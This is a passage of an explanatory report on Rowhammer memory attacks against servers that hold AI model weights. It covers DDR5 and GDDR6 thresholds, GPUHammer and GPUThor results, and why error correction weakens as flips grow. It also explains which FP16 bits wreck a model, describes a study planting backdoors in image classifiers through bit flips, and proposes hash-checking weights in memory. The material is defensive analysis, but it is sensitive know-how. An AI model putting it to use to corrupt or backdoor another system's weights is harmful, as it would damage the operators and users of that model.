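Owners can switch back to the old mode, but they lose the extra protection. Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed a Rowhammer attack in a real incident and considers the practical danger to home PCs limited. The default is easier to justify on shared machines, where customers run programs alongside those of strangers, but the reported change applies to Ryzen boards for PCs.

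### PRAC and memory that cannot be upgraded

PRAC would close the gap that attacks on TRR exploit, because it gives every row its own counter. But in September 2025, 17 months after PRAC became an option in the DDR5 standard, Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* stated that current DDR5 systems did not support it. Google, which helped to develop PRAC, expected it in upcoming versions of DDR5 and in LPDDR6, the next standard for low-power memory. It is unclear whether any product with PRAC has gone on sale since.

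A firmware update cannot add PRAC to existing memory, because the counters are part of the chip. The memory controller also has to respond to the chip's alerts, so a buyer needs both a new module and a processor that supports PRAC.

TRR in modules already sold is equally hard to change because its trackers are part of the chip. DDR4 owners cannot switch to RFM either, because that command arrived with DDR5. They can increase the refresh rate if the firmware allows it, or replace the module with another DDR4 module, whose TRR may not be better. In most phones and many laptops, the memory is soldered to the board, so replacing it usually means replacing the device.

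Error correction on server modules helps protect against Rowhammer without new memory chips, but it was designed for occasional faults, not for an attacker who chooses where to cause them. Google considers current error-correcting codes unable to detect such attacks reliably. It also sees little value in encrypting memory without a cryptographic check that the data is unchanged, because the processor would decrypt a corrupted block without detecting the error.

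## Model weights in dense memory

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training and uses to turn an input into an answer. A server copies them from disk into memory once, then reads them for every request, often for days. Most programs regularly overwrite their data, which replaces any flipped bits with correct ones. The server doesn't overwrite the weights, so a flipped bit stays until someone reloads the model.

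Even frequent reads of the weights open each row too rarely to cause Rowhammer failures. If a server reads the whole model 100 times per second and opens every row ten times on each pass, each row is activated 32 times in a 32 ms refresh window. The weakest DDR4 row on record fails only after 3,840 activations of each neighbour. The danger comes from other programs that open nearby rows much more often.

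### One flipped bit in a 16-bit weight

FP16, a common 16-bit format, uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction. For ordinary values, the number is

±(1 + fraction ÷ 1,024) × 2^(exponent − 15).

A weight of 0.03125 is 2⁻⁵, so its stored fraction is 0 and its stored exponent is 10, or 01010 in binary. The table shows how flipping one bit changes the weight.

| Bit that flips | Direction | New value |
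|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 to 1 | −0.03125 |
| Exponent bit worth 16 | 0 to 1 | 2,048 |
| Exponent bit worth 8 | 1 to 0 | 0.00012 |
| Exponent bit worth 4 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0 to 1 | 0.046875 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 to 1 | 0.03128 |

Most weights in a typical model lie between −2 and 2, where the top exponent bit is always 0. Only a flip from 0 to 1 can therefore cause the largest error, and in DDR4 such flips tend to need fewer hammers than flips from 1 to 0. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format, flipping the highest of the eight exponent bits multiplies a small weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

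Integer formats limit the damage from a bit flip. An 8-bit integer weight takes one of 256 evenly spaced values, and a single flip moves it by at most 128 steps, half the range.

### How many weak rows a large model covers

A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 GB. With rows of 8 KB, as in many ordinary memory modules, that is

140,000,000,000 ÷ 8,192 ≈ 17.1 million rows,

each holding 4,096 weights. On the graphics cards discussed later in this section, a row holds only 2 KB, so the same model would fill about 68 million rows.

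For several assumed shares of weak rows, the table shows how many of the 17.1 million rows would have a threshold below the defence's setting and so be at risk. The last column gives the chance that an attacker who can disturb only 100 randomly placed rows finds at least one weak row among them.

| Share of rows below the setting | Rows in the model | Chance of at least one in 100 rows |
|---|---|---|
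| 1 in 1,000,000 | 17 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,709 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17,090 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 170,900 | 63% |
| 1 in 2 | 8.5 million | almost 100% |

The share of rows exposed depends on how outdated the defence's setting is. A setting that is only slightly too high, perhaps because the guardband was too small, exposes just the weakest few rows. But a defence set to act at 10,000 hammers, the lowest DDR4 threshold measured in 2020, would act too late for roughly half of the rows in Micron's recent DDR4 chips, because the average row in those chips fails at 9,000 to 10,000 hammers.

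These totals overstate what most attackers could do. A program can disturb only rows close to the ones it can open. When a model fills most of a memory, nearly all of its rows lie between other rows of weights, and a separate program can reach only those at the edges. If one row in 10,000 is weak, an attacker limited to 100 rows has a 1% chance of reaching a weak one, even though the model covers 1,709 weak rows. A flip at a random position has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting a top exponent bit.

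An attacker who can influence where the weights are stored has a much easier task, because one weak row anywhere in the memory they can test is enough. If 1 in 10,000 rows is weak, a search of 100,000 rows would find about ten. In *GPUHammer*, the first published Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card, the researchers searched their own memory for weak rows and then got the victim's weights placed there.

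### Thresholds in graphics memory

*GPUHammer* covers three NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) with their optional error correction switched off. The RTX A6000, a workstation card, has 48 GB of GDDR6, a type of memory made for graphics cards. The laptop RTX 3080 also uses GDDR6, while the A100, a data-centre accelerator, uses HBM2e, a successor to HBM2. The researchers hammered four banks of each GPU for 30 hours per bank, using patterns with 8 to 24 aggressor rows. They found eight flips on the A6000, at least one in each tested bank, and none on the other two GPUs.

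To estimate the threshold, the researchers hammered during only some of the refresh intervals and reduced that share until the flips stopped. The lowest result was about 12,300 activations of each aggressor row within a 23 ms refresh window. They call this close to earlier DDR4 results, but the units differ. Each flip needed only one aggressor row, on one side of the victim, so the GDDR6 cells failed after fewer total activations than the weakest DDR4 chip of 2020 (20,000) but more than the weakest recent DDR4 row (7,680). Refresh and TRR were also running, so the cells' true threshold may be lower.

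The hammering pattern also limited how high a threshold the test could detect. In the largest pattern, 24 rows shared about 393,000 activations per window. Each row received roughly 16,400, so a cell with a higher threshold could not flip.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) raised that ceiling by activating the aggressor rows up to 6.6 times as often as in the earlier pattern. With error correction off, they tested four workstation cards with GDDR6, spending a day on each of four banks per card, and ran the *GPUHammer* pattern on the same cards for comparison. The last column of the table gives the number of 16-byte words in which exactly two bits flipped.

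| Card | Lowest threshold | Flips, *GPUHammer* pattern | Flips, *GPUThor* pattern | Words with two flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 12,300 | 22 | 57,247 | 53 |
| RTX A5000 | 15,800 | 658 | 94,389 | 306 |
| RTX A4500 | 13,600 | 19 | 18,756 | 15 |
| RTX A4000 | 12,400 | 23 | 18,192 | 13 |

The new pattern caused more flips because it reached many cells with higher thresholds. A card's minimum threshold also poorly predicted its total flips, since the A5000 had the highest minimum threshold and by far the most flips.

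The four minima may look more similar than they are because Lin and colleagues measured them on cells that the older pattern had already flipped, so a threshold much above 16,400 could not have appeared in the table. The measurements show that some cells in these cards fail at 12,000 to 16,000 activations, but are a weak basis for comparing GDDR6 with other memory or for detecting a trend.

### Damage to working models

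*GPUHammer* used four of its bit flips against five image classifiers with FP16 weights. It made 50 attempts for each model and flip, shifting the model in memory so that the flip hit a different weight each time, and reported the worst result.

Two of the flips landed on the top exponent bit and reduced the models' average accuracy from 71.3% to less than 0.1%, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two landed on fraction bits and lowered the average by 0.02 percentage points. Choosing the most damaging of 50 attempts exaggerates the effect of a single random flip, but not by much for the top exponent bit. For one of the two flips in that bit, the most damaging of the first two attempts removed 20% of the models' accuracy on average, and the most damaging of the first eight removed more than 99%.

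When the researchers tried the same attack on models with 32-bit weights, none of their eight flips hit the top exponent bit. The number format and a flip's position within a word can therefore matter more than how many flips occur.

A backdoor is harder to notice than a fault that makes a model answer at random, because it changes the answer only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) created backdoors by flipping bits in model weights stored in three 8 GB DDR4 modules, one from each major maker. The models, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, sorted small images into ten categories, and the trigger was a patch in the corner of the image.

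The backdoored models classified close to 90% of the images with the patch as the chosen category. Their accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%, compared with 90% to 94% before the attack. Backdooring the 8-bit versions took between 70 and 434 bit flips, spread over 13 to 48 pages of 4 KB.

The patch itself accounts for much of that success. On the Micron module, Roy and colleagues also tested a defence that kept ResNet-20's weights out of every page where they had found flips. The attack's success fell from 95% to 62% for 8-bit weights and from 90% to 49% for 32-bit weights, the same rates as the patch achieved with undamaged weights. The bit flips therefore added 33 and 41 percentage points. Between 7.1% and 60.9% of the pages tested had flips, depending on the module, so the defence would keep weights out of much of the memory on weak modules. It also relies on a complete list of weak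 pages, which is hard to compile when thresholds drift.

Weaker memory makes precise changes harder. The earlier OneFlip attack needs to change only one bit, but on these modules hammering also flipped other bits nearby. VGG-16's accuracy on normal images fell from 93.3% to 75.2% on the module with the fewest weak pages, and to 52.5% and 66.7% on the other two. Lower thresholds make it easier to ruin a model, but an attacker who wants to change it unnoticed has to plan for the extra flips, as Roy and colleagues did.

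None of these experiments used a large language model. The 32-bit version of VGG-16 takes up about 61 MB, so a 140 GB model is about 2,300 times larger. A weight of 2,048 among values far below 1 is likely to disrupt any network, but these experiments can't be used to estimate how many random flips a large language model could tolerate. It is even less certain how the backdoor result would apply to one, because choosing the pages required testing the model repeatedly with different sets of flips. Roy and colleagues repeated their attack on the larger ResNet-50 but left language models to future work.

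### Error correction as flips become more common

NVIDIA's first response to Rowhammer was error correction. In a July 2025 notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), the company said that the A6000 had been attacked with error correction disabled and that enabling it stopped the attack. This was true at the time because the eight bit flips were all in different rows. In a December 2025 notice on *GPUHammer*, AMD also pointed to the error correction available for its GDDR6 products.

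Customers do not always have the protection of error correction. According to *GPUBreach* (2026), two cloud providers offered A6000 and A4000 cards with it off by default. Error correction slows programs by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of the memory.

The error-correcting code on these cards adds one byte to every 16 bytes of data, which hold eight 16-bit weights. Like the code in server memory, it corrects one wrong bit and detects two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error in a fourth bit. The hardware then flips that bit, counts the error as fixed and passes on the damaged data.

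If flips land at random, the number of words with two of them grows with the square of the number of flips. For n flips spread over W words, it is about

n² ÷ (2W).

A bank of the A6000 has about 8.4 million 16-byte words and had an average of 14,311 flips. The formula gives 12 double flips per bank, or 49 across the four banks; Lin and colleagues found 53. For the A5000, the formula gives 265, and they found 306. Chance therefore explains most of the double flips, so there is no need to assume that neighbouring bits are especially weak.

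Single-error correction therefore loses its value quickly as thresholds fall. On the four cards, 6.6 times as many activations produced between 143 and 2,602 times as many flips, so the number of flips rose roughly with the third to fourth power of the activation count. If it follows the fourth power and every cell's threshold halves, the same attack causes 2⁴ = 16 times as many flips, 16² = 256 times as many words with two flips and 16³ = 4,096 times as many with three. The exponent is uncertain because the two attacks used different patterns. A sixth power, close to the DDR3 results of 2014, would give 64 times as many flips and 4,096 times as many words with two flips.

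The 2020 bench tests lead to a similar conclusion. Single-error correction in DDR4 provided at most a 2.78-fold gain, which a fall in the threshold of about two-thirds would cancel.

Lin and colleagues also ran their attack with error correction on, but only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three cards gave them no way to enable it. On the A6000, four banks produced 94 errors that the code detected but could not correct, about one per hour of hammering, and one error that it missed. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack defeated error correction on all four cards, which the experiment did not show.

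A detected error stops every program on this type of card, and the card is unusable until someone resets it. A model would therefore usually stop working instead of giving wrong answers. However, for about 10 ms after the error, programs kept running and the damaged data remained readable. The researchers used both detected and undetected errors to gain full administrator rights on the host computer. With detected errors, this worked only if the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can access, was off, but the undetected error worked even with it on.

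NVIDIA has since broadened its advice. Its new notice recommends error correction together with the IOMMU, data-centre products and monitoring of memory errors, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity among research institutions. OSG warns administrators not to rely on error correction alone.

Monitoring corrected errors could give early warning of an attack, because single flips are much more common than double ones. With error correction off, the A6000 had about 1,080 flips for every word with two flips, and the A5000 had about 308. An attacker searching a card at random would therefore usually cause hundreds of corrected errors before the first uncorrectable one. An attacker who already knows where the weak bits are would cause far fewer. Lin and colleagues found that the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

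### Data-centre accelerators with HBM

Large models usually run on accelerators with HBM, and researchers have not publicly demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on one, though they have tried two kinds. The *GPUHammer* patterns caused no flips in four banks of an A100, and Lin and colleagues found none in 1 GB of the HBM2 on an A30.

Neither result shows that the cells are strong, since bench tests have flipped bits in HBM2 at 14,531 hammers. On the A6000, the *GPUHammer* patterns barely reached the threshold of the weakest cells, so a slightly higher threshold would have prevented every flip. The attack on the A30 was much stronger, but Lin and colleagues had designed it around how TRR works in the A6000's GDDR6. TRR that acts more often or tracks more rows could stop it even if the cells are just as weak. The same attack also failed on several newer cards with GDDR6, and the researchers could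 not tell whether the cells or the defences were responsible.

Error correction is more extensive on these accelerators. *GPUHammer* lists HBM2e, HBM3 and GDDR7 among the memories with on-die ECC. On-die ECC may have hidden bit flips on the A100, since switching off the accelerator's own error correction does not necessarily disable the ECC inside the memory.

NVIDIA states that on the A100 and H100, an uncorrectable error affects only the application that encounters it, while other programs continue to run. This removes the simplest way for one customer to stop another's model. This containment does not help when the error-correcting code handles three bit flips as if they were one, because the hardware then detects no uncorrectable error. Lin and colleagues write that newer data-centre accelerators still use this kind of code.

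An attacker's opportunity depends mainly on who shares the accelerator, because all these attacks require running a program on the same machine. Sending prompts to a model does not allow this. Some cloud services let customers take turns on one GPU while their data stays in memory, and the attack on model accuracy assumed this arrangement. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature instead gives each customer separate memory channels, so two customers' data never share a bank. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode assigns the whole accelerator to one customer. A company that serves a large model from accelerators it uses alone therefore faces little risk from other customers, but untrusted code within its own systems could still hammer the memory.

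The GDDR6 results therefore apply only partly to HBM. The arithmetic for double flips should hold wherever flips are scattered and common, and a flipped exponent bit does the same harm in any memory. The GDDR6 thresholds and flip rates do not apply to HBM. According to *GPUHammer*, nobody had studied the thresholds of HBM2e or HBM3 by 2025, because no open test equipment existed for them.

### Checking weights against a stored hash

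Unlike most data, weights should never change while the model is running, so an operator can check them against the original file. The operator first computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for each block of the file. A program then rehashes each block in memory at intervals and compares the results. The hashes will almost certainly differ if any bits have flipped, however many, so the check also catches errors that the error-correcting code has missed or made worse. It would detect a backdoor as easily as a ruined exponent, while a test of the model's accuracy could easily miss the backdoor.

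The integrity check must read the copy of the weights in memory. Roy and colleagues point out that their bit flips exist only in that copy, so an auditor who reloads the model from disk examines clean weights and destroys the evidence. The reference hash also has to come from the original file. If the operator computes it from memory after an attack, the damaged weights will pass every later check.

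A shorter interval between checks uses more memory bandwidth. Reading 140 GB once an hour takes 39 MB per second, which is negligible for an accelerator that can read hundreds of gigabytes per second. Reading it once a minute takes 2.3 GB per second. A flip at a random time goes undetected for half the interval on average, so with an hourly check the model would use a damaged weight for about 30 minutes, and the check cannot undo the answers given in that time.

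The hash check also covers only the weights, so it would miss flips in the intermediate results of a calculation, in the program's code or in page tables, which record where each program's data is stored. *GPUThor* describes an attack on page tables that gives the attacker full control of the host computer. An attacker with that much access can alter the reference hashes or the program that compares them, unless the operator keeps both on a separate machine that reads the weights by a route the attacker does not control.

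Reloading a damaged block repairs the data, but the same cell can flip again if the new copy goes into the same row, so the operator should also stop using that row or move the model. Hash checks limit how long a damaged model stays in use, but they do not prevent the flips.
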